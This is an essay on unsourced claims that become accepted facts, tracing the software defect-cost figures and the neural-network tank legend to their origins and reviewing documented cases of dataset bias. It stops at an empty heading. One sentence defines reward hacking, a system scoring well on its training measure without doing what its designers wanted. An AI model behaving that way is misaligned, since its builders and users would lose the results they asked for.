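# Citation Leprechauns and the Neural Network Tank Story

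## How an unsourced claim becomes an accepted fact

The neural network tank story is a cautionary tale that circulates among artificial intelligence researchers. An army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them, and the network does very well. Then somebody notices that the tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. In other versions, the cue is the brightness of the pictures or the time of day. Gwern Branwen concludes in *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* that the incident probably never happened.

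Branwen classifies the tank story as a leprechaun, a widely repeated claim whose citations lead to no adequate source. Ideally, a chain of citations ends at a primary source, the document in which the people who had the data or saw the event first reported it. Leprechauns differ from the failed experiments that have troubled psychology and medicine, where a real study turns out to be wrong. They arise from carelessness that accumulates with each retelling, and the study at the end of the chain may be missing, irrelevant or fictional.

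People tell the tank story to illustrate several different failures in machine learning. Overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold even for new examples from the same collection. Engineers look for it with a held-out test, which checks the trained system on examples they kept out of its training. Dataset bias is a flaw in how people collected the examples that lets a system succeed on them by using a cue that fails elsewhere. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to train or judge a system without doing what its designers wanted.

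### Bossavit's method

The word "leprechaun" in this sense comes from *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering* (2012), a short e-book by Laurent Bossavit, a software developer turned consultant. Bossavit told Josiah Renaudin, in the interview *Better Thinking for Better Software*, that he started out writing a guide to agile practices, a family of methods for building software in short cycles. He wanted to cite the research behind each practice but kept failing to find it. In the book, he looks for the original evidence behind several of the profession's "ground truths", such as the tenfold difference between good and bad programmers. He compares what he found to the telephone game, in which a rumour changes as it passes from person to person.

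His search method is simple and needs only a browser. It starts with an exact-phrase search for distinctive wording from the claim, with the results sorted by date. People who copy a claim tend to copy its wording, so the oldest results should be closest to its origin. The next step is to follow the citations back from the oldest result until a document presents its own data or the trail ends. This step takes most of the work, since the documents may be behind paywalls or survive only in someone's filing cabinet.

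Some claims have a real source that is too narrow to support them. Many writers state that 56 percent of all bugs in a typical project originate in the requirements, the written account of what the software should do. Bossavit told Renaudin that he traced this claim to one author writing about one company, and perhaps about one project. He thinks the claim spreads because of the number. "56 percent" sounds as though somebody counted, whereas "many bugs come from the requirements" sounds like an opinion.

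### The defect cost claim

The defect cost claim is that a software error costs far more to fix the later it is found. Its most quoted figures come from Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, which has sold over three million copies. Pressman writes that an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design would cost 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing, and between 60 and 100 after release. He describes these ratios as "based on actual cost data collected for large software projects" and cites "Implementing Software Inspections", course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute dated 1981.

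Pressman identified his source as course notes, which are weak evidence, but later authors dropped that label. In 2003 a group of computer security writers listed the same item as an IBM "monograph" and didn't mention Pressman. In 2006 Mukesh Soni wrote on the business website iSixSigma that the institute "has reported" the figures, presenting a class handout as an IBM finding. He also garbled the figures, writing that an error found after release costs up to 100 times more than one found in the maintenance phase. Maintenance happens after release, and the chart beside the sentence shows something else. Bossavit searched for the garbled wording and got about 130 hits on the web, two in published books and nine in scholarly articles. The people who copied the sentence probably hadn't read any IBM source, or read the sentence itself carefully.

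Debunkers can make mistakes too. In May 2016 Bossavit could find no trace of a Systems Sciences Institute at IBM, suspected that Pressman had misremembered the name of a different IBM school, and mocked his profession for citing reports from institutes that did not exist. He kept looking, and found old advertisements and staff biographies showing that IBM did run a Systems Science Institute, on Wilshire Boulevard in Los Angeles. It was a training unit that taught courses to managers and computer professionals. It was open by 1967, and IBM had renamed it by 1982. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, which is that the institute taught and did not do research, nobody has produced the data behind the ratios, and any data there were must date from 1981 or earlier.

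The stronger version of a claim spreads more easily than the qualified one. In *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things, the software consultant Hillel Wayne wrote that the IBM study "doesn't exist" and that the chart was, as far as anybody knows, "completely made up", though he mentioned that the institute might have been a training programme. Within days the technology press had the story, and Slashdot's *Everyone Cites That 'Bugs Are 100x More Expensive To Fix in Production'* carried a headline suggesting that the study "Might Not Even Exist". But an instructor in 1981 may well have shown a class real numbers from real projects, and outsiders can't distinguish missing data from invented data. Branwen gives a parallel from nutrition, where a well-known 1981 article blamed spinach's reputation for iron on a misplaced decimal point. A later investigator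 found no such error behind the myth, and others have since criticised that investigation.

Besides IBM's course notes, people cite a 1999 conference presentation by Robert Grady of Hewlett-Packard to support the defect cost claim. In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit tracked it down after a long search. People who cite Grady print a bar chart in which a requirements error costs more to fix the later the team detects it. Grady's own chart instead compares errors that surface after release by when they arose, with the earliest ones costing the most. The two charts cannot come from the same measurements, because each holds fixed what the other varies. In a 1989 article, probably about the same study, Grady also admits that the researchers had not accurately recorded repair times and had used averages from other studies instead. Anyone who cites Grady as independent confirmation is therefore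 partly citing the earlier literature again.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) reviewed that earlier literature in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to his related work. They could identify nine sources with real project data, including the four Boehm had used, but the underlying numbers for most of these are no longer available. They also examined a table in a 2004 NASA report that lists nine "studies" of the cost of software errors. Only Boehm's book used data from multiple projects. Four entries were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, one extrapolated from defect counts on a single project, and two gave no traceable source.

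Pressman's ratios are a leprechaun by any standard. The general claim that late fixes cost more has better support, because some people at IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere once took some measurements, though few of their readers could check them.

### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the general claim on new data from 171 commercial projects between 2006 and 2014. Developers on these projects had logged their working time by the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a task, such as an inspection or a round of testing, by the number of defects it dealt with. The result therefore included each defect's share of the meetings and test runs, as well as its repair.

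If Pressman's ratios held, a design error that took 11 minutes to deal with in design review should have taken close to three hours in testing. The median was 11 minutes in unit testing (of single pieces of code), 17 in integration testing (of the pieces together) and 13 in testing of the whole system. Requirements errors went from 13 minutes in requirements review to 33 in integration testing, the steepest rise in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference between an earlier and a later phase was for errors from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes in requirements review and 24 in unit testing. This was a threefold increase, compared with the 40- to 100-fold rises before delivery that the older sources had reported.

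Several limitations are good reasons not to treat this as a refutation. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a management method that has developers review their work early and keep careful records. Two of the four researchers worked for the organization that developed it. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. The data stop at delivery, so they cannot test Pressman's most famous figure, the 60 to 100 units after release. The researchers reply that the older sources show a steep climb well before delivery, which should have appeared in these data. That seems fair for the period before delivery, but it leaves the figure for after release untested.

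The study also ignores how severe the defects were. The researchers argue that errors that took very long to fix would show up in the upper percentiles, and they report the 90th percentile as well as the median. But if one late defect in fifty takes a team three weeks, the average time to fix late defects will rise sharply without changing either figure. Wayne, in Computer Things, points to an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix were problems such as clashes between features and poor performance of the whole system. Careful design catches such faults more easily than careful coding does. Based on this and similar fragments of evidence, Wayne tentatively believes that late bugs do cost more, depending on what one means by "late", "bug" and "cost", while granting that no single study settles it.

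Olwen Morgan raised the more general objection in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (Morgan, 2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Morgan distinguished "not true" from "not proven". Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was true before Andrew Wiles proved it. Morgan added that controlled trials in software engineering are so costly and difficult that one should expect a lack of hard evidence whether or not a claim is true. Another member of the list, Les Chambers, had wanted to bin the book, arguing that the rising cost of defects is "the basis for spending millions" on checking software.

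Morgan is right about the logic. Tracing citations shows how much support a claim has, but it cannot show that the claim is false. One reader of *Diseased disciplines* went further and argued that the defect cost claim needs no statistics, because any programmer can see that later code builds on earlier decisions and that undoing those decisions means redoing the code. Bossavit answered that on large projects other effects, many of them social, swamp such clear ones. Even if the reader is right, the argument only shows that late fixes often cost more. It does not establish the figures of 15 or 100 that people put into budgets. Chambers's millions are a reason to want better evidence for those figures.

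### Why nobody notices

If a chain of citations leads to no source, the first person to follow it to the end should discover that. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to use misprints to estimate how rarely people follow citations. Suppose an author cites a paper and gets one digit of a four-digit page number wrong. There are thousands of ways to get a page number wrong, so a second author who prints the same wrong number almost certainly copied it from somebody's reference list.

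They looked at a famous physics paper of 1973 with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most popular one had appeared 78 times. At least 196 − 45 = 151 of the authors had therefore copied. Give the other 45 the benefit of the doubt and treat them as readers of the original, and the share of readers comes out as distinct misprints divided by all misprints:

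R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

This estimate is too high, because someone who copies a reference can also introduce a new misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, then consults the original with probability R or copies the reference with probability 1 − R, and in either case makes a new error with some small probability. The model gives an R of 0.22, and a version that allows for the time misprints take to spread gives 0.17. From these results, they concluded that about 20 percent of those who cite a paper have read it.

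The 80 percent figure is open to some doubt because misprints are evidence of copying, and an author who copied a reference may still have read the paper. A physicist might have studied it closely as a student and, ten years later, copied the page number from a colleague's bibliography. Simkin and Roychowdhury accept that this is possible but think it is rare, because before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original. That is true only if the author had the original at hand. On the other hand, they count as a reader anyone who consulted the original or a reliable database when compiling the list, so some of their readers may not have read the paper either. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) instead estimate that 70 to 90 percent of citations are copied, which is a safer claim. Branwen thinks 80 percent non-readers is too high,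 but not by enough to argue about. He also cites an older count that found less copying. Of 148 papers that cited both a well-known biology textbook and an article whose title the textbook had got wrong, 23 percent repeated the wrong title.

A more direct approach is to open the cited work and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) checked 250 random citations in leading journals this way and found an error rate of 25 percent. In a medical study, first authors helped judge whether others had cited their papers correctly. The study's main set covered 4,912 citations of heavily cited papers from the Mayo Clinic's kidney division. About 15 percent of the citing articles contained at least one inaccurate citation, compared with 11 percent for a smaller set of papers from Belgrade. The most common error,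 in 38 percent of the cases, was to cite a finding that the paper did not contain.

Only about a fifth of the inaccurate citations in that study repeated a mistake from an earlier citing paper. In most cases, the author introduced the error. Inherited mistakes still matter more than their number suggests, because each one makes the claim look better supported to the next reader.

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) gives the most detailed picture of that process. Greenberg, a neurologist, studied a single belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The belief is that β amyloid, a protein known from the brains of Alzheimer's patients, builds up in the patients' muscle fibres and damages them. He collected all 242 papers in the main medical index that addressed the belief and the 675 citations connecting them. Ten of the papers contained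 data on whether the protein was in the fibres. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six undercut it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven.

The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations that went to these ten. Authors left out the other six, though nobody had rebutted them. Even the laboratory behind the supportive papers left them out, although it had produced two of the six itself. Review articles also contributed much to the belief's acceptance. Of all the paths a reader could follow from paper to paper through supportive citations, 95 percent ran through four reviews, all by one research group and none containing new data. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors cited both sides evenly, five of the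 six neglected papers became authorities too.

The main belief had real data on both sides, so it was not a leprechaun, but Greenberg found a claim within it that was closer to one. A paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and later authors cited that paper as stating that the deposits come first, though nobody had done an experiment in between. Nine of the 37 citations supporting this claim about timing were to papers that did not discuss timing. Other authors cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, and almost the same thing happened to IBM's course notes. Greenberg studied one belief in one specialty, so the study does not show how common such networks are, but it does show that they can form without anyone lying.

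Language models can now supply references to works that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that papers in four large research collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They counted how far untraceable titles exceeded the rate before language models came into use, then extended the trend from August to the end of the year.

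## The tank story and the search for its source

The tank story is often told with specific numbers. In the 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train the network on half of each set, and it classifies all the training photographs correctly, as well as the 100 they held back. The researchers hand the network to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks.

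A network that had merely memorised its 100 training photographs would have failed the held-out test on the other 100. But the weather differed between photographs with and without tanks in the same way in both halves, so a network that could only tell cloud from sun passed. In this form, the story is about dataset bias. Other versions blur the difference between dataset bias and overfitting. In Dennis Polis's version (2012), the network fails on the first new photographs it is given, as an overfitted network would, but Polis still blames the weather.

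### The versions

Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty versions of the story for the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and almost every detail varies among them. In a 1994 chemistry review, Royston Goodacre and two colleagues credited the story to the BBC television programme *Horizon*. They put the tanks in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's weather. A lecturer at Rice University in 2002 set it in the Gulf War, with robot tanks whose network had learned to tell flattering photographs of friendly tanks from blurry spy photographs of enemy ones. The robot tanks did nothing on a clear day but started firing when it was hazy. Gordon Rugg (2007) attributed the work to NATO researchers, whose network failed in front of the officers they hoped would fund it. In Blay Whitby's version (2012), the photographer took pictures of the army's tanks in the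 morning and of the empty range after lunch, so the network relied on the angle of the shadows. The older researchers became suspicious when it answered "tank" for a picture in which a sand dune hid the tank completely.

The most eminent person to tell the story was Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence and a well-known critic of the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. In a 2011 video, he described a friend in Italy whose perceptron could distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to tell the two groups apart, and his friend checked and agreed.

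Minsky then told the tank story. In his version, a perceptron perfectly separated photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. A few hours later, the embarrassed researchers discovered that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, so one set of pictures was a little darker, and the machine was measuring the total amount of light. Minsky didn't mention the weather or a failed test at the Pentagon. He also gave no names and placed the story only at "one of our research institutions", which Branwen points out is vague compared with the Bach story, in which Minsky personally found the trick.

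Disagreement of this kind doesn't prove that nothing happened, because people garble real events too. Robert Grady's chart of defect costs existed, whatever his readers later did to it. Branwen's better argument is that the references for the tank story lead only to other retellings. A garbled true story can usually be traced to some obscure document that differs from the popular version but is recognisably its origin. His example is the tale that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence expected one student to solve computer vision in a summer. Their proposal survives, and in it ten researchers hope for a significant advance on one or more problems in two months.

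### The search

People have been asking for the source since at least September 1994, when Fernando Pereira told the story on the RISKS mailing list and asked whether it had happened or was only neural-network folklore. Neil Fraser put a version online in 1998, with the same numbers that Yudkowsky later used, and commented, "This story might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter."

Readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, discussed the story's source in 2011. One suggested a report on images that the military had collected at Fort Carson in November 1993. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the blogger Jeff Kaufman ruled that report out because the story had already appeared in print in 1992.

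The 1992 text is "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do", an article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart. Nobody has found an earlier printed version. The Dreyfuses call the story "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks) and give no source. Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, also published in 1992, has nearly the same passage but omits the words "the legend of". It adds that the army photographed the tanks "on a later day", which makes the change of weather easier to believe. It is unclear which text he wrote first, but the book presents the legend as fact. IBM's defect cost figures similarly lost their label of "course notes".

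The story was already circulating by then. A BBC documentary series broadcast a similar one in November 1991, and Branwen thinks it came from Dreyfus. One of Branwen's readers remembers hearing the story on a master's course in 1990, and Chris Brew remembers a version from 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

Kaufman concluded that somebody had probably made up the tank story to illustrate a common mistake. Even the early tellers had called it a legend or possibly apocryphal. It also lets listeners feel superior to the experts of the day, even though those experts knew their field. Many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to say what really happened.

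Kaufman had assumed that the events could have happened only five or ten years before 1992. In October 2017, after a commenter found a 1964 paper about tanks in aerial photographs, Kaufman added a note saying he had been wrong about this. He was also not quite right that nobody had come forward, because someone had done so in an email to Yudkowsky in February 2013.

### Evidence from the 1960s

The email came from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s and had many military customers. He wrote that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a "random net" trained to detect tanks in a picture. At the end of the talk, Fredkin said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks was taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without tanks on a cloudy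 day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

Branwen treats Fredkin's remark as a speculative question, but Fredkin remembers asserting that the weather in the pictures differed and suggesting that the net was using the difference. Even if he was right about the pictures, that wouldn't show what the net had learned, and he doesn't claim that anybody checked. He was also recalling the remark after fifty years, by which time the finished story was famous.

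Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall wrote the 1964 paper at Philco, a Ford-owned electronics company. They used film that a U-2 spy plane had taken of army tank exercises at Fort Drum, New York. Their apparatus scanned a small patch of film, with any tank already in a standard position, and converted it to a grid of ones and zeros that emphasized edges. It then divided the grid into 24 overlapping blocks of eight by eight points. The researchers had used 50 samples with tanks and 50 without tanks to calculate, for each block, the weighting of the points that best separated the two groups. Each block's result in effect counted as a vote for or against the presence of a tank.

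They tested the system on 100 new samples, again half with tanks and half without. Every sample with a tank got at least 11 of the 24 votes, and every sample without one got at most 7. A cut-off of nine votes would have sorted all 100 correctly.

That makes 200 samples, half of them held out, and a perfect result, as in Yudkowsky's version. Branwen notices that the counts match, but this could be a coincidence, since 50 and 100 are numbers anybody would invent. The Dreyfuses give no numbers, and among the versions Branwen collected, these numbers first appear with Fraser in 1998. If they come from Philco, they reached Fraser through a source other than the Dreyfuses.

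The Philco work did not fail, however. In a 1991 foreword, Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough that the army agency sponsoring it classified the final reports, so the team could not publish them. The funding the team had expected then went to a group working on optical methods.

The team had also thought about brightness in advance. In a 1962 report that Branwen tracked down, they describe applying a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point of an image with its neighbours, and they note that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest form, the calculation is

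L = left + right + above + below − 4 × centre

If the whole photograph becomes brighter by b, the four neighbours add 4b to L and the centre subtracts 4b, so L stays the same. Branwen therefore doubts that the system could have learned to tell the photographs apart by overall brightness, even if they had differed in it.

That seems right for a uniform change in brightness. But strong sunlight also increases contrast, which enlarges the differences between neighbouring points, and casts shadows, which have edges. In the Dreyfuses' version, the network learned to recognise shadows, so the Laplacian is a good answer to Fredkin's objection but a much weaker one to theirs. Branwen's only argument against the shadow explanation is his impression that the army took the photographs in similar lighting.

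### Branwen's reconstruction

Branwen thinks Fredkin's remark was about the Philco work. On this account, Kanal and Randall present early results between 1960 and 1963, with Fredkin in the audience. Fredkin raises brightness as a possible flaw, and nobody there can settle the matter. People repeat the remark because it is a good one, and in the retelling the possible flaw becomes an actual one. The army classifies the work and the team moves on, so no publication corrects the rumour. Tellers now know how the story ends but not the details, so each has to invent a reason for the difference in brightness and a way for the researchers to discover it. Eventually the story reaches Dreyfus, who puts it in print, and later writers copy his version.

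Some of the later versions fit this well. Pereira's 1994 version has a defence contractor and two sets of images that differ in average intensity, and it doesn't mention weather. Minsky's is about the total amount of light. Tom White recalls that when Minsky told the story in classes at MIT around 1997, the results were supposed to be classified. Neither version looks like a copy of the Dreyfuses', so an older story about brightness may well have survived by word of mouth.

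The 1964 WESCON, an electronics convention in Los Angeles, is a suitable candidate for the meeting. Kanal and Randall gave a talk there called "Target Detection in Aerial Photography" on 26 August. The date comes from a 1968 paper they wrote with their colleague T. J. Harley, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

No document places Fredkin at a talk by Kanal or Randall, and his memory doesn't match their work well. By August 1964, the team had known for two years how to remove absolute brightness, so the speaker could have answered him at once. Fredkin remembers two pictures of one field, whereas Philco had 200 samples, though a speaker might have shown only two. He also remembers a trained "random net", but the Philco engineers set their weights by statistical calculation and were dismissive of "learning machines" in their 1968 paper. They argued that when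 all the examples are available at once, a machine that adjusts itself step by step can at best match the result of a single calculation.

Secrecy also explains less than Branwen needs it to. In the 1968 paper, the team openly discussed the detection of armoured vehicles in detail. They wanted tests on samples independent of those used in the design, and they calculated how accurate a detector would have to be. Each photograph required six billion decisions, covering a million positions, 60 orientations and 100 kinds of target. To keep to one false alarm in 100 photographs, the machine could make only one such error in 600 billion decisions. They warned that even 99.9 percent correct recognition showed, "more often than not", that a technique was unsuitable. These engineers seem unlikely to have handed the Pentagon a machine because it had got 100 held-out photographs right. They could also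 have answered a rumour about brightness in the paper but did not mention one, perhaps because they had never heard it or because it was about somebody else's machine.

Branwen also argues that Fredkin, who was well connected in a small field, would have heard if anybody had confirmed his suspicion. However, Fredkin might not have heard if the army had classified the results.

The story could have come from some other military programme. Branwen thinks this unlikely, because after half a century he would expect to find spin-offs, further papers or declassified reports. But *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023) shows that such traces can be easy to miss. From 1963 to 1966, the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which studied spy-plane and satellite film, tried to develop the perceptron, an early neural network, into a tool for its analysts. The CIA released some of the documents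 in 2005, but O'Connor, who spent his career in this branch of intelligence, says that nobody had published an account of the perceptron evaluation before he did.

O'Connor does not report a tank failure. The centre's staff complained instead that somebody had to standardise the scale and orientation of each image before the perceptron could recognise anything in it. In the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex* (1963), they noted that the perceptron's developers were now putting most of their effort into preparing the images. A design paper attached to that report describes a plan to find some objects by comparing each point with the average of a frame of points around it. A uniform change in brightness would not have affected that comparison either.

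When the centre dropped the perceptron in January 1966, its staff listed several other military systems for recognising targets and wrote that all of them had "serious deficiencies" for operational use. One was Minos II, which the Stanford Research Institute had built with army money. It was a neural network that learned by training, and its builders tried it on tanks in aerial photographs, so it resembles the machine in Fredkin's email more closely than Philco's does. Hawkins and Munsey worked closer to Los Angeles, at Newport Beach, and their *Automatic Photo Reading* (1963) described a technique for detecting and counting simple objects in aerial photographs. Nobody has connected Fredkin with either group, or identified the speaker whose talk he criticised.

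## Whether a network can learn the weather instead of the tank

In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the 100 tank pictures are all cloudy and the 100 forest pictures are all sunny, and the researchers hold out half of each set for testing. The network might memorise the training pictures, learn the rule "dark means tank", or learn what a tank looks like. The table shows how often it would be right in each case. The last column is for pictures from a later trip, when half of each set is cloudy.

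| What the network learned | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Pictures from the later trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual pictures | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| "Dark means tank" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| What a tank looks like | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the later trip, "dark means tank" is right about the cloudy tanks and the sunny forests. If half the pictures contain tanks, its score is

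½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The held-out test can therefore detect overfitting but not dataset bias, and holding back more pictures from the same days wouldn't help. The researchers need pictures in which the weather is unrelated to whether a tank is present.

The Dreyfuses, Fraser and Yudkowsky all get this right, since their networks pass the held-out test and fail only on later photographs. Fernando Pereira does too, specifying that the difference in brightness was present in both the training and test sets. Andrew Ilachinski's version (2001), which Branwen quotes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, is muddled in the same way as Polis's. Ilachinski's network has learned the time of day, yet it does no better than chance on images outside the training set. That makes sense only if those images came from a different shoot, which he doesn't mention.

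### Branwen's technical argument

Branwen argued that a neural network built in 2017 could make the mistake in the story but probably wouldn't. The argument rests mainly on five features of how engineers build and check image networks.

Engineers usually rescale the pixel values before training. If they do this for each picture separately, every pixel value x becomes

x′ = (x − m) / s

where m is the average of that picture's pixels and s is their spread. Cloudy and sunny pictures then have the same average brightness, and "dark means tank" stops working. Philco's Laplacian had a similar effect in 1962. But engineers often use a single m and s for the whole collection, and in that case the dark pictures stay darker than the rest. Neither version removes shadows or clouds.

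Engineers also randomly crop, flip, recolour, brighten or darken the training pictures. A network that trains on dark and light copies of every tank can't rely on brightness. But while these alterations weaken the cues they disturb, they can make a network rely more on others. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to name which of three huge web collections an image came from. Guessing would score 33.3 percent, and twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4 percent. The network scored 84.7 percent on held-out images, but only 76.8 percent when trained without random alterations. Alterations make individual images harder to memorise, so the network has to learn patterns found throughout a collection, which in this task are the dataset bias. The network still scored about 81 percent when Liu and He distorted the colours of all the training and test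 images.

They also ran a control that matches the top row of the table above. They drew three pretend collections at random from a single real one, so there was no bias to find. A network could memorise small training sets perfectly, but it scored about 33 percent on held-out images.

Branwen next argues that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images in 2017, pass small filters over a picture and tend to pick out edges and simple shapes instead of average brightness. Like the Laplacian, this argument is a better answer to Fredkin's version of the story than to the Dreyfuses'.

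Pretraining is the most interesting of the five. Engineers rarely train an image network from scratch on a few hundred pictures. They usually retrain one that has already learned from a large, varied collection such as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories. Branwen argues that a simple shortcut rarely works across so many categories, so the network starts out with a strong bias toward shapes that retraining won't easily remove.

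A toy model supports Branwen on the story as people tell it. Describe each picture by two numbers: t is +1 if there is a tank and −1 if not, and b is +1 if the picture is dark and −1 if it is bright. The network calculates

score = u × t + v × b

and answers "tank" if the score is positive. In the story, t equals b in every training picture. Each step of training therefore changes u and v by the same amount, and the difference u − v stays where pretraining left it. A tank in sunshine has t = +1 and b = −1, so its score is exactly u − v. If pretraining gave more weight to shape than to brightness, the network gets the sunny tank right without ever having trained on one.

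The protection weakens once some training pictures break the pattern, because training then changes u − v as well. If the evidence for a tank is sometimes unclear, as it is in real photographs, the best-scoring model will put some weight on the weather. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proves that, in simple models of this type, the starting weights have a lasting effect only in directions in which the training data don't vary.

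They then tried something close to the tank story on real networks. They tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint indicated the category in training but not in testing. Pretrained networks did hardly any better on these test photographs than networks trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. Pretraining did help when the tints in testing were absent from training. As a rule of thumb, pretraining helps a network handle unfamiliar conditions but does little to stop it relying on misleading cues. Better data helped more. Retraining on 64 examples chosen to remove a bias produced a more reliable classifier of hair colour than retraining on the whole of a large collection of faces.

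Branwen's last safeguard is the heatmap, a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on the network's answer. In one demonstration Branwen cites, hiding the treads in a photograph of a tank affected a network's answer, but hiding the sky did not. Heatmaps have also caught real mistakes. AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020) describes a heatmap for "tench", a kind of fish, that highlighted human fingers, because most of the training pictures showed people holding up their catch. The example also weakens the argument about many categories, since a cue can be useful for just one category.

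A heatmap helps only if it marks the cue the network uses and a person can recognise that cue as the wrong one. Google PAIR shows that a method that covers one small box of the image at a time can miss a watermark the network depends on. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) recounts a harder problem, in which networks have predicted patients' race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it.

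### Cases with a source

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, made almost exactly the mistake in the story. His project photographed insects of 54 classes in alcohol. The specimens were boxed by class, and the student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". Photographing the specimens in random order would have broken the link between class and day. Branwen quotes this account from Dietterich himself, while the tank story has no first-hand witness.

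Branwen also cites a 2017 competition to classify fish in photographs from fishing boats. One entrant's pretrained network seemed to solve the problem almost immediately, because the boat in the picture was enough to predict the fish, but it then failed on the competition's own validation set.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced the game of naming the dataset an image comes from. With twelve collections and methods older than today's networks, their classifier was right 39 percent of the time, while guessing would score about 8 percent. They also trained classifiers to pick out images containing a car and tested them on other collections. Branwen quotes the result for a classifier trained on ImageNet, whose average precision fell from 57 percent on ImageNet to 36 percent on a collection called PASCAL. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks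 images with cars above images without them, not the percentage of correct answers.

This is a poor example of dataset bias because PASCAL was harder. Even a classifier trained on PASCAL scored only 35 percent on it. A fair comparison tests classifiers on the same images. Across six collections, classifiers averaged 53.4 percent on the collection they had trained on, while classifiers trained on the other collections averaged 27.5 percent on the same images.

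Branwen is reassured that no score dropped to nearly zero, but even a random ranking would score about 5 percent, because each test had 50 images with cars and 1,000 without. A classifier trained on one of the older collections, Caltech-101, scored 7.5 percent on another, SUN09, so it was close to useless there.

The best-documented case is medical. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and hospitals in Indiana. The paper measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays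 from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The likely reason is that 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any of them, scores 0.861. A network trained to tell these two hospitals apart was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image gave it strong clues, but most other regions were enough by themselves to identify the hospital. When the researchers selected X-rays so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. The researchers had pretrained all the networks on ImageNet and tested them on held-out X-rays, but neither precaution prevented the problem.

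The drop from 0.931 on the mixed test to 0.815 in Indiana seems to have come mostly from the hospital cue inflating the mixed-test score. On each hospital's X-rays separately, the combined network did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. In Indiana it did better than both single-hospital networks, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. A stronger cue may harm the network. When the researchers gave Mount Sinai 99 times the NIH's rate of pneumonia, the Indiana score was 0.641. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so all its scores are imprecise.

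### Current models

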